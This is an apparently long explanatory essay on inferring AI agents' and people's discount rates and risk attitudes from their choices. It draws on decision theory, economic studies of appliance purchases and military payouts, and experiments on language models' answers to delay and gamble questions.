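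The choice also doesn't reveal why extra money is worth less to the agent. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, but cheap wire runs out, so the number it can make is the square root of the dollars it spends. It can make about 6.3 paperclips with $40 and 10 with $100, so a 50% chance of $100 yields an average of 5. It takes the $40 even though it is risk-neutral about paperclips. If wire were available at a constant price, this agent would gamble, but an agent that valued each extra paperclip less than the last might still take the $40. An observer therefore has to know what the money can buy before attributing the choice to the agent's goal.

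An agent that chooses cautiously at low stakes may still have an insatiable goal, meaning that no amount would be enough. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many satiable preferences and one insatiable preference is insatiable overall. For example, suppose an agent gets 1 unit of utility from finishing a job that takes $40, plus 0.001 for every dollar it has, because it always wants more of something else. It values a sure $40 at 1.04 and a 50% chance of $100 at 0.55, so it takes the $40. But it would give up the $40 for a 50% chance of any prize above $1,080.

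Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so is cheap. This is compatible with the objection. A payment of $40 would keep the agent in the example from gambling on moderate prizes but not on enormous ones. Forethought's utility function has an upper limit, so an agent whose preferences fit that function at all stakes would not have this problem. But a single choice about $40 cannot show whether an agent's utility has such a limit.

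### Deadlines and lasting states

The same difficulty arises with time horizons. An agent that wants only to have a dataset ready by Friday won't pay extra for a server that will last for years. An agent that wants an archive readable in a hundred years may spend everything it has on durable storage today. The first agent has a shorter horizon than the second, though neither needs to discount the future.

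Discounting would not change the second agent's choice. Every plan it considers pays off in year 100, so discounting multiplies the value of each plan by the same number, and the agent still chooses the plan most likely to succeed. Even with a low γ, it will seem extremely patient unless it also has a goal that pays off sooner.

Discounting matters when a goal covers many dates, but then it is hard to separate from the goal. Suppose an agent wants a website to be online, values every day online equally and discounts with a daily γ of 0.9. It behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't discount but whose goal gives each day 10% less weight than the day before. As with the rewards that fit any γ, we can't tell from behaviour which description is right. Forethought treats the time horizon as part of the goal. It describes an AI as having a long-term goal if the AI cares about more than the immediate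 future.

Changing the end date, as in the four-part test, can show whether a deadline comes from the operator or from the goal. If the agent's goal is specifically to have the dataset by Friday, extending the deadline won't change its behavior.

Caution can also shorten an agent's horizon. With α = 0.01, the first $400 gives an agent that starts with nothing about 98% of the utility it could ever get from money. Even if it doesn't discount the future, it will prefer $400 now to $1 million in a year if it thinks there is a 3% chance that the million will never arrive. Turning down a 2,500-fold return makes it look extremely impatient, but it is only avoiding a small risk.

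### Theories that separate the attitudes

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, so its attitude to risk can involve more than the value it places on different amounts. Expected utility theory explains preferences by an agent's beliefs and utilities. Buchak adds a third attitude, a function r that converts probabilities into weights (*Buchak on risk and rationality*, 2014).

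To apply her theory, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and call their utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting outcome i or something better. The agent then maximises

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Risk-weighted expected utility counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

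Suppose every credit is worth 1 to an agent with r(p) = p². It values an even chance of 100 credits or nothing at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so it takes the sure 40. The hundredth credit is worth as much to it as the first, so its caution doesn't come from diminishing returns or from needing a fixed amount.

The table compares this agent with three expected utility maximisers. Each figure is the smallest sure amount, to the nearest credit, that an agent would accept instead of an even chance of the two outcomes.

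| Agent | 100 or nothing | 10,000 or nothing | 100 or 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs exactly 40 credits | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | 38 | 69 | 63 |
| Utility is the square root of credits | 25 | 2,500 | 64 |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p², every credit worth 1 | 25 | 2,500 | 52 |

All four take a sure 40 over an even chance of 100 or nothing. The last two agree on every gamble between a prize and nothing, because both value a probability p of winning x credits at p²x. They differ only when the worse outcome is also worth something. Given a choice between a sure 60 and an even chance of 100 or 36, the square-root agent gambles and Buchak's agent takes the 60. An observer can therefore distinguish the two kinds of caution, but not with the choice in Forethought's proposal.

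Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a problem for Buchak's theory. As Buchak describes it in *Replies to Commentators*, money is really a gamble over what it might lead to. The same applies to any resource. Suppose an agent cares only about whether someone proves a theorem, and each credit adds one percentage point to the chance of a proof. Taking 40 credits gives a 40% chance, and the toss gives a 50% chance. Since r rises with probability, the agent prefers the toss (0.25 to 0.16), just as an expected utility maximiser would. For a goal that can only succeed or fail, r never changes which option is best. An agent that is cautious in Buchak's sense may therefore show no caution about resources.

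Defenders of expected utility can also redescribe the outcomes. Having nothing after turning down a sure 40 may be worse than simply having nothing, because of the regret. If we count that difference as something the agent values, its caution becomes part of its goal again. Redescribing outcomes can accommodate the same preferences as Buchak's theory, but it makes the goal include how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself.

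Forethought also objects that Buchak's theory violates the standard axioms of expected utility. Agents that satisfy those axioms are immune to the usual "money pumps", series of trades that leave an agent with less than it started with. A sophisticated AI might therefore reason its way out of a risk attitude that violates them. If so, caution in very capable agents is more likely to reflect what different amounts are worth to them. But this is speculative, and Buchak denies that rationality requires the axioms.

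Economists have also separated caution from a dislike of uneven consumption over time. The logarithm in the stockpile example set both attitudes at once. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed a class of preferences in which the two can differ. The agent first uses its attitude to risk to convert its uncertain future into a sure amount that it values equally. It then combines that amount with what it has now, using its willingness to shift consumption between periods.

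Suppose two agents weight this period and the next equally, and both consider an even chance of 100 credits next period as good as a sure 25. One cares about the simple average of the credits it uses in the two periods. The other cares about their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if either amount is small. Each agent can have 50 credits in both periods, or wait and have 20 now and 90 later. Waiting raises the simple average from 50 to 55 but lowers the harmonic mean from 50 to about 33, so only the first agent waits.

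Nothing in this choice is random, so risk aversion can't explain the second agent's refusal. Impatience can't either, because the agent gives both periods equal weight. An observer who overlooked its dislike of lean periods would see it refuse to give up 30 credits now for 40 later and infer a γ below 0.75.

*Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model* describes another way to mistake this attitude for a short horizon. When the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is exactly 1, an agent's best plan for spending and saving doesn't depend on future conditions. If an observer raised the return on saved credits and the agent's spending didn't change, the agent might seem to ignore the future even if it was saving most of what it had.

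### Two senses of goal content

The theories of Buchak and of Epstein and Zin separate an agent's attitudes without specifying what it values. "Goal content" can mean the outcomes an agent values, such as paperclips or proofs. It can also mean how their value adds up over amounts and time, including deadlines, diminishing returns and the point at which the agent has enough. In this second sense, time horizon and risk attitude are often part of the goal, so an acquisition that reveals them also reveals something about the goal.

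In the first sense, there is a good case that they are separate. Forethought points out that two AIs could both be paperclip maximisers, caring only about paperclips, yet one could be risk-neutral about money and the other highly risk-averse. Agents that wanted staples or pens could have the same two attitudes. So we can't infer which of these objects an agent wants from its attitude to risk, or the reverse.

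Some evidence from training supports this separation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training a small model to make cautious choices between low-stakes gambles. With one method, the model chose the safe option at astronomically high stakes around 65% of the time, up from 2.45%. The caution also carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. If training had changed only how much the model valued money, we wouldn't expect its choices about lives to change. But the transfer was incomplete, so the attitude wasn't fully independent of what was at stake.

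Patience and caution may also be hard to separate from each other. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse by having them imitate copies that had been given a written description of that character. All four also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The study tested the models with written questions, so the results may reflect how the models describe themselves more than how they would act.

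The best argument against separating attitudes from goals also comes from Forethought. Suppose a rational AI wants as many paperclips as possible on average and knows that each dollar always buys one more. It must then be risk-neutral about money. Training it to be risk-averse would have to change what it values, give it false beliefs about money or make it irrational. Forethought considers a change in values the most likely, because the other changes would harm the AI's performance elsewhere in training. On this argument, a rational, well-informed agent that is cautious about money cannot have certain goals.

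Caution can be evidence about which outcomes an agent values, because some goals tend to go with certain attitudes to risk. Finishing a task usually takes a limited amount of money, while an agent making as many paperclips as possible can always use more. If 80% of agents with a task to finish would take the $40, but only 20% of agents that want as much of something as possible would, then taking it favours a task by 4 to 1. The choice still wouldn't help distinguish an agent that wants paperclips from one that wants staples. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* also notes that an agent may be reckless because its developers matched it to a reckless user, so the choice might not reflect the agent's own values at all.

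The claim therefore holds in a limited form. Acquisitions can reveal how value adds up for an agent without revealing which of many similar objects it wants. How the agent then uses a resource may reveal more. Forethought suggests paying AIs and letting them spend the money on almost anything, partly because their purchases could reveal what they ultimately value. If an agent takes the $40 and orders wire, that strongly suggests it wants paperclips, though buying computing power would leave its goal hidden.

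## Evidence from people: discount rates inferred from purchases and payouts

Economists have inferred people's patience from their purchases since at least the 1970s. They have an advantage over someone watching an AI agent, because they know roughly what the buyer wants. A household buys an air conditioner to keep a room cool, and would rather spend less doing it. If patience is hard to measure even when the goal is known, it will be harder to measure in an agent whose goal is hidden.

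### Paying more for an air conditioner that costs less to run

*Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables* (Hausman, 1979) studied 65 US households that had recently bought room air conditioners. More efficient models cost more to buy but less to run. Across the market, a model with an efficiency rating of 8.0 used about 6% less electricity than one rated 7.5 and cost about 3.5% more. As with the server, the higher price and the later savings imply a break-even discount rate.

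Hausman estimated how strongly purchase prices and expected running costs affected which air conditioner people bought. An extra dollar on the price deterred the average buyer about as much as an extra 23 cents a year in running costs. Air conditioners lasted about ten years, so a buyer who didn't discount would have paid the extra dollar to save 10 cents a year, and a buyer with a 5% discount rate would have paid it to save 12 cents. Requiring a saving of 23 cents implies a discount rate of about 26% a year, or a γ of 0.79.

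The estimated discount rate depends on how long buyers expected the machines to last. With the median lifetime of 8.5 years instead of the mean, the rate is 24%. When Hausman allowed efficient models to have different lifetimes from inefficient ones, the rate fell to about 15%.

The implied rate also varied enormously with income.

| Income class | Households | Implied discount rate | Equivalent γ per year |
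|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 6 | 89% | 0.53 |
| $10,000 | 15 | 39% | 0.72 |
| $15,000 | 16 | 27% | 0.79 |
| $25,000 | 17 | 17% | 0.85 |
| $35,000 | 8 | 8.9% | 0.92 |
| $50,000 | 3 | 5.1% | 0.95 |

Hausman warns that the figures at both ends are very uncertain because they rest on so few households. He adds that taxes should produce some of this pattern even if rich and poor are equally patient. If a bank pays 10% interest and the government takes half, the saver keeps 5%, but savings on an electricity bill aren't taxed. People in high tax brackets should therefore accept a lower return on an efficient appliance, though tax can't explain a rate of 89%.

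In a comment on the article, also titled *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables*, Gately reported similar calculations for refrigerators, which gave rates from 45% to 300%. People probably aren't that much less patient when buying refrigerators than when buying air conditioners, so something besides patience must affect at least one of these estimates.

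### A lump sum or an annuity

Choosing between two payments doesn't require guessing at future electricity prices and repairs, as buying an appliance does. To reduce its size in the early 1990s, the US military offered people who agreed to leave either a lump sum or a series of annual payments. *The Personal Discount Rate* (Warner and Pleeter, 2001) used the choices of more than 65,000 of them to estimate discount rates.

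Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017) set out the terms in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*. The lump sum always equalled six annual payments, and the payments continued for twice as many years as the person had served. For example, an enlisted member with seven years of service could have $16,655 at once or $2,776 a year for 14 years. The break-even rate was 17.5%, and 95% of people in this position took the lump sum. An officer with 15 years of service could have $94,114 at once or $15,686 a year for 30 years. The break-even rate was 19.8%, and 30% of such officers took the lump sum. Overall, about half of the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

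These choices show that most enlisted personnel behaved as if their discount rates were above 17.5%. They don't show how far above, because nobody was offered terms with a much higher break-even rate. To estimate an average, Pleeter and Warner had to assume how rates were spread across people. If the spread follows a bell curve, the average is 35.4% for enlisted personnel and 10.4% for officers. If it follows a log-normal distribution, which rules out negative rates and has a long upper tail, the averages are 53.6% and 18.7%. The officers' figure also depends on a correction, because those who chose to leave weren't typical of all officers. Without that correction, the bell-curve estimate for officers is about 18%.

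People also tend to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. Pleeter and Warner calculated that about half of the gap between officers and enlisted personnel arose because officers were choosing between larger amounts. Anyone comparing two agents' patience should therefore offer both the same stakes.

A later choice in the same organisation implied much lower discount rates. Between 2001 and 2007, service members in their fifteenth year could take $30,000 immediately in return for a smaller pension. Simon, Warner and Pleeter analysed about 13,500 survey responses from people who had faced this choice. Among enlisted personnel, 48.5% had taken the money, at an average break-even rate of 7.5%. Their estimated average discount rate was 7.2% after inflation, compared with 4.3% for officers. Because enlisted personnel split almost evenly between the two options, their estimate relies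 less on assumptions about people with extreme rates than the earlier one.

Inflation accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the difference. After subtracting those points, the lower of the two earlier estimates for enlisted personnel is still about 32%, more than four times the later one. Horowitz and colleagues attribute much of the gap to circumstances. The military announced the earlier programme suddenly, during a recession, and people who were about to lose their salaries may have needed cash to live on while they looked for work. The pension choice didn't coincide with a change of career. The two groups contained different people, but it is hard to believe soldiers had become four times as patient in about ten years.

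Discount rates also vary widely from person to person, which an average doesn't show. A 2004 survey asked enlisted personnel to imagine trading part of their pension for a lump sum, starting at $75,000 and raising the offer each time they refused. Someone who turned down $100,000 but accepted $125,000 had a rate between 17.5% and 23.5%. About 11% accepted the first offer, which implies a rate above 34%, while 35% refused even $300,000, which implies a rate below 3.5%. The average was 12.8% and the median 7.9%. These choices were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than the real choices, but the repeated offers gave both upper and lower bounds on most people's rates.

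### How caution inflates the estimate

All of these calculations treat each dollar as equally valuable. The theory of discounting applies to utility, but the survey *Measuring Time Preferences* explains that experimenters use money because they can't easily hand out utility. Using money causes an error when each extra dollar is worth less to the recipient than the last, as it is for a risk-averse person in expected utility theory.

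Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 kroner now and 125 kroner in a year. An observer who assumes risk neutrality infers a discount rate of 25%. But if the person's utility is the square root of the money, 125 kroner is worth only about 12% more than 100, so the true rate is about 12%. The other 13 points compensate for the lower value of the extra kroner. For a risk-seeking person, the observer would underestimate the rate. If utility were the square of the money, the same indifference would imply a rate of about 56%.

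Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, therefore measured attitudes to both risk and time in a sample of Danish adults. They used choices between gambles to estimate how quickly the value of extra money fell as the amount grew, and corrected the discount rates inferred from choices between payment dates accordingly. Because participants were generally risk-averse, estimating the two attitudes together lowered the discount rate from about 25% a year, the figure assuming risk neutrality, to about 10%.

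The right size for the correction depends on what else people have to spend. In the example above, the rate fell from 25% to 12% because the person had no other money at either date. If they already had 1,000 kroner to spend at each date, an extra 100 or 125 would hardly change the value of each krone, and the same square-root utility would give a rate of about 24%. To correct an agent's discount rate for caution, an observer needs to know what the agent already holds and whether it can save what it receives.

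The correction also takes a curve measured with gambles and applies it to delays. An agent's aversion to risk can differ from its dislike of uneven amounts over time, as Epstein and Zin's model of preferences allows. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) estimated the curve from delays alone. *Heterogeneous risk and time preferences* places their work in the same literature on measuring the two attitudes together. Their participants divided a budget between an earlier and a later date, and each unit left until later paid more. If extra money quickly loses value for someone, they should spread the budget fairly evenly. Otherwise, they should put everything on whichever date is worth more to them. Andreoni and Sprenger found that extra money lost much less value than choices between gambles suggest. If so, Andersen and colleagues corrected too much.

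Critics of this method point out that participants usually put the whole budget on one date. Such a choice only sets a limit on how quickly extra money loses value, so the estimate depends heavily on the minority of divided budgets and on the statistical model. The disagreement also affects what an observer needs to measure. If one curve governs both gambles and delays, testing an agent's caution improves the estimate of its patience. Otherwise, the observer has to use choices that involve no chance to measure how much the agent dislikes uneven amounts over time. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) later repeated in *Discounting Behavior* that some control for the curve is essential.

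### What else a high rate can mean

Suppose an economist has correctly allowed for caution and a household still demands a 25% return from an efficient air conditioner. The household may be impatient, but it may also be unable to borrow. In standard theory, someone who can borrow and save freely at the market interest rate will adjust their spending until their own discount rate equals it. Their choices between sums of money paid at different dates would then reveal only the interest rate. Horowitz and colleagues explain that people who can't borrow as much as they want will behave as if their discount rates were higher than the market's.

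Hausman notes that credit cards in most US states charged 18% at the time, between his estimates of 15% and 25%. A household with card debt at that rate, however patient, would do better to pay it off than to spend the money on an appliance that returns 12%. Similarly, in the military data, about 84% of those who took the $30,000 used some of it to pay down debt. Horowitz and colleagues regard this as a sign of high discount rates, but a patient person would also pay off an expensive loan.

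More recent survey evidence fits this explanation without proving it. NBER's *Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing* reports that Newell and Siikamäki asked 1,200 US homeowners to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in a year. About half had a discount rate of 11% or lower, and rates tended to be higher among people with low incomes or low credit scores. Those people may have had to act impatiently because lenders refused them credit, but impatient people may also run up debts and damage their credit scores.

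Buyers may also overlook running costs. Nearly all air conditioners sold in the years Hausman studied carried a label with an efficiency rating. He thought buyers had enough information to choose sensibly, but he didn't assume that they all did the arithmetic. Other buyers may read the label and doubt it. Either problem can have a large effect on the inferred discount rate. A household with a true discount rate of about 3% that counts only half of the promised savings will make the same choice as a fully informed household with a rate of 26%. Hausman thought uncertainty was not enough to explain the high rates, but he didn't measure what buyers believed.

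At least 92% of respondents in the pension study knew about the main cut to the pension, and those who took the $30,000 generally knew more about the terms than those who refused it. Inattention therefore can't explain most of those choices, but it may explain some of the regret. Only around 60% of the takers said afterwards that they had decided correctly, compared with over 90% of those who kept the larger pension. The takers who thought they had made a mistake knew less about the differences between the two schemes.

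A buyer who expects to move may not benefit from the full life of an improvement. A household that doesn't discount at all but expects to use its air conditioner for only 4.3 years will also demand savings of 23 cents a year for each extra dollar it spends. Hausman mentions the explanation that Americans move often and don't fully recover the cost of improvements when they sell their homes. This explanation fits insulation better than room air conditioners, which a household can usually take along.

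So the same purchase could come from an impatient buyer, a patient buyer in debt, a sceptical buyer or a buyer who is about to leave. Even an economist who knows what all four want from the machine can't tell which of them bought it. An operator's spending rules can have the same effect on an AI agent as a credit limit has on a person. An agent that is allowed to spend only 50 credits this month can't buy a server for 100, so it will rent one even if it plans decades ahead.

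Looking at several of a person's choices helps in estimating their discount rate. A third of the enlisted personnel in the pension study were also putting money into a voluntary savings plan that had returned 3–5% a year after inflation, with no matching contribution from the government. Horowitz and colleagues argue that people with discount rates above that range wouldn't have done this. If so, even 7.2% may be too high an estimate for many of these savers.

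### Whether the rate stays the same

An estimate of someone's patience is useful for prediction only if it still applies later. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, measured discounting among about 1,400 people over two years, using choices with real payoffs. The group's estimates didn't change overall, and individuals' results in different years were highly correlated by the standards of earlier research. Some individuals' results did change, and information from their tax records didn't explain why.

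*Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) reports a study that measured the same people repeatedly over several weeks. Their discounting varied systematically even in that time, which suggests that a single measurement can hide real fluctuation. The two results are compatible because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average. The average is enough to predict how many households will buy efficient air conditioners, but predicting what one household or agent will acquire next would require several measurements of that household or agent at different times.

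## Experiments on language models: choices over delay and risk

Many researchers have given language models, which are systems trained to predict text, the kinds of questionnaire that psychologists and economists give people. They can put the same question to a model thousands of times. If a model's answers imply roughly the same discount rate or risk attitude however the questions are worded, an AI agent built on that model may have stable preferences that its acquisitions could reveal. If the answers depend on the wording, a γ inferred from the purchase of a server may reflect only the circumstances of that purchase.

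### From a switching point to a discount rate

The standard test is a series of forced choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses eight such questions. The later reward is always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier one arrives in one week and falls by a cent per question, from 20 cents to 13. The model replies with the number of the question at which it would first choose to wait.

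That number bounds the discount factor for the three extra weeks. A model that switches at question 3 chooses 19 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but chooses 20 cents in four weeks over 18 cents in one. Its three-week discount factor is therefore between 18/20 and 19/20. Assuming exponential discounting, raising both bounds to the power of 52/3 gives the range for the yearly γ.

| First question at which the model waits | Three-week discount factor | Equivalent γ per year |
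|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.41 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

The list can only distinguish degrees of extreme impatience. The average buyer in Hausman's air conditioner study (γ = 0.79) would switch at question 2, and so would an agent that hardly discounts at all.

Longer questionnaires vary both the amounts and the delays, and researchers can fit the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt) to the answers, with t in days. Each question has a value of k at which the two options are equally good. For $50 today or $60 in 40 days, it is (60/50 − 1)/40 = 0.005. A respondent with a lower k should wait. Researchers estimate k as the value that best separates the questions on which the respondent waited from those on which it didn't.

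### Patience that depends on the question

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a 27-question instrument of this kind in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The models tested had a discount rate, k, below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply. For example, $60 in 40 days is worth about $39 today at the human rate and about $52 at a k of 0.004.

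These models seem patient, but their patience changed when they reasoned step by step before answering. A model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) became more biased towards the present, while one with eight billion became more patient.

The estimates may not carry over to other questionnaires either. On the list of eight questions, a k below 0.005 implies switching at question 2 or 3, while the human k of 0.013 implies switching at about question 5 or 6. In a conversation that Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce, a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family first answered 5 and later 4. Those answers are closer to the human rate than to the rate that Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who worked mostly with another Qwen3 model, found for models. One conversation with a different version is weak evidence, but a stable discount rate should have produced similar answers on both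 questionnaires.

Mazyaki and colleagues also tested how much prompts changed the models' answers. They told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the average three-week discount factors. These averages could range only from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both designed to reason before answering, came close to it. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine living through a national disaster. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference.

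Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. They would pass any test of consistency, but their answers aren't good evidence of a stable preference, because a model that gives the same number whatever the prompt may be ignoring most of the prompt. At the other extreme, a small Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested something more basic, which is whether models want more compensation for a longer wait. Their questions offered a smaller amount, usually today, or a larger one after a delay of between one week and six months. They then fitted the formula

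chance of waiting = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the extra delay, r is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For an impatient agent, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive. The premium at which it is indifferent, −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂, then rises with the delay.

For Qwen3-4B, the required premium fell as the delay grew. Suppose a model requires 20% more to wait 30 days but only 10% more to wait 180 days. A dollar is then worth about 83 cents to it if it arrives in 30 days and about 91 cents if it arrives in 180. No γ below 1 or positive k can produce this pattern. Most of the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models that Tak and colleagues tested lacked the expected shape. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, but even its required premiums changed when the researchers turned its reasoning on or off. An observer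 could still calculate a discount rate from any single choice by one of the other models, but that rate would not predict the model's other choices.

### When the prompt sets a deadline

The four-part test described earlier relies on agents responding to an announced end date. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by asking a language model 960 investment questions. The model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

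The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, nevertheless chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward had almost no effect. With no deadline, its preference had stayed the same when the order changed. Of 29 other models given the same questions, only large commercial systems and their close relatives (the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3) chose the deliverable option 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

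An agent that ignores deadlines would look extremely impatient in the four-part test, so an observer should first check that the agent can use a stated deadline. The commercial models' success is also a reason not to generalise from the other experiments described here, most of which used much smaller models. Choosing the only option that can arrive in time shows that a model can plan within a horizon given in the prompt, but not what horizon it would use if the prompt left that open.

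### Changing choices from inside the model

A model might produce patient answers without representing time in any useful way. To test this, Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which are the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This and other methods pointed to components in layers 17 to 35. A simple classifier using only layer 26's activations distinguished short-term from long-term content with 99.2% accuracy.

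The researchers then added a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations to push it towards long-term answers. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%. Pushing the other way favoured short-term answers. The vector also shifted open-ended writing between dealing with immediate emergencies and planning strategy. Stronger pushes made the text worse.

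So the model represents time horizons, and changing its activations can change its choices. But information in the activations doesn't necessarily control the choice. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier worked best. The same region also contained information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated. And a model would need to represent patience to write convincing answers for a patient character, so finding the representation doesn't show that the model itself is patient.

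### Gambles stated in words

Tests of risk attitude use a similar series of choices. For example, one set of questions in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) has nine choices between a fixed amount and a gamble with stated odds.

Tak and colleagues asked models to choose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B behaved almost exactly like a risk-neutral agent and showed little sign of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Many models that answered without reasoning hardly responded to the difference in average payoff.

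*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o was risk-neutral when choosing between gambles. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that models have stable attitudes to risk that differ between designs and generations. The evidence is therefore better for a consistent risk attitude than for a consistent discount rate, at least when the question states every probability and payoff.

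Acquisitions rarely come with stated probabilities. Tak and colleagues also had models choose between two urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with an unknown mix, where drawing red from either won the same prize. A risk-neutral agent with no reason to expect more of one colour in the unknown urn should be indifferent, but most models almost always chose the known urn. A model that looks risk-neutral in a questionnaire might therefore avoid a server whose failure rate it doesn't know, and an observer could mistake this for ordinary risk aversion.

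Prompts can also override a model's usual attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express fear, it almost stopped gambling. When they told it to express anger, it accepted some gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount. Adding emotion vectors to its activations had similar but weaker effects.

One of their transcripts shows why we shouldn't call the fearful answers risk aversion. The model could save one life for certain, or take a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five and a 75% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more lives whatever happens, so no attitude to risk could justify turning it down. The model calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose to save one because it was instructed to act afraid and took that to mean avoiding uncertainty.

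Training may produce a more durable attitude than prompting. Dhoot and colleagues made models more risk-averse through training and found that the amount of training text mattered far more than the other features they varied. They leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough to rely on when offering to pay a model for its cooperation.

A model's stated prices can also be inconsistent. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell ordinary objects, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, with an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. Someone who could hold it to both prices would gain an average of $2.72 each time they bought an object from it and sold it back. The four-part test begins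 with the highest price an agent will pay for a server. For a model like this one, the answer would depend on whether it already owned the server.

### Choices inside a task

Deciding whether to take a job is more like acquiring a durable resource than answering a question about 20 cents is. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave openly available models a job-search problem. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer. Accepting the job pays its wage every day for life, while rejecting it keeps open the chance of a better offer. The worker also has a small chance of dying each day.

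Suppose the benefit is 50 a day, every offer is equally likely to be 60 or 100, and there is no risk of death. Accepting 60 is worth 60/(1 − γ). Holding out for 100 is worth 50/((1 − γ)(1 − γ/2)), which is more whenever γ exceeds 1/3. A worker who accepts 60 therefore has a γ below 1/3. Cook and colleagues used the same reasoning with a range of wages. They found the lowest wage each model would accept and calculated the γ that would make it the best threshold.

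Larger models usually had a clear threshold, but it did not always correspond to a possible value of γ. Among experiments with a clear threshold, the researchers could estimate γ in 874 of 1,080 for Gemma 3 27B and 273 of 618 for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. The smallest model accepted almost every offer, sometimes even wages below the benefit.

The average estimates of the daily discount factor ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar received in 30 days is worth about a tenth of a cent today. The estimates also varied widely within each model, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for most.

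These figures probably measure mistakes more than impatience. The model's instructions were to maximise its lifetime income, so its only reason to discount future income was the risk of death. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would have a γ of 1 before allowing for that risk. A lower estimate means the model either disregarded the instructions or misjudged how long to hold out.

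The models' response to the risk of death supports this interpretation. A higher risk should make a worker less choosy, just as a higher hazard rate makes a server less attractive. But raising the risk had no detectable effect on the thresholds of seven of the eight models, and it made OLMo 2 choosier. A small daily risk may matter little to an agent that already discounts steeply, which could partly explain the lack of effect in the seven models but not why OLMo 2 moved in the wrong direction.

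Cook and colleagues described the same problem as a job search, as the sale of a good and as the sale of a financial asset, and the estimates changed substantially with the description. With comparable settings, the estimated γ for Mistral Small 3.1 was about 0.18 when it was selling an asset and 0.64 when it was looking for a job. For Phi 4, γ was about 0.58 when selling an asset and 0.20 when looking for a job. Phi 4 would therefore appear more patient than Mistral Small 3.1 if judged on asset sales, but less patient if judged on job searches.

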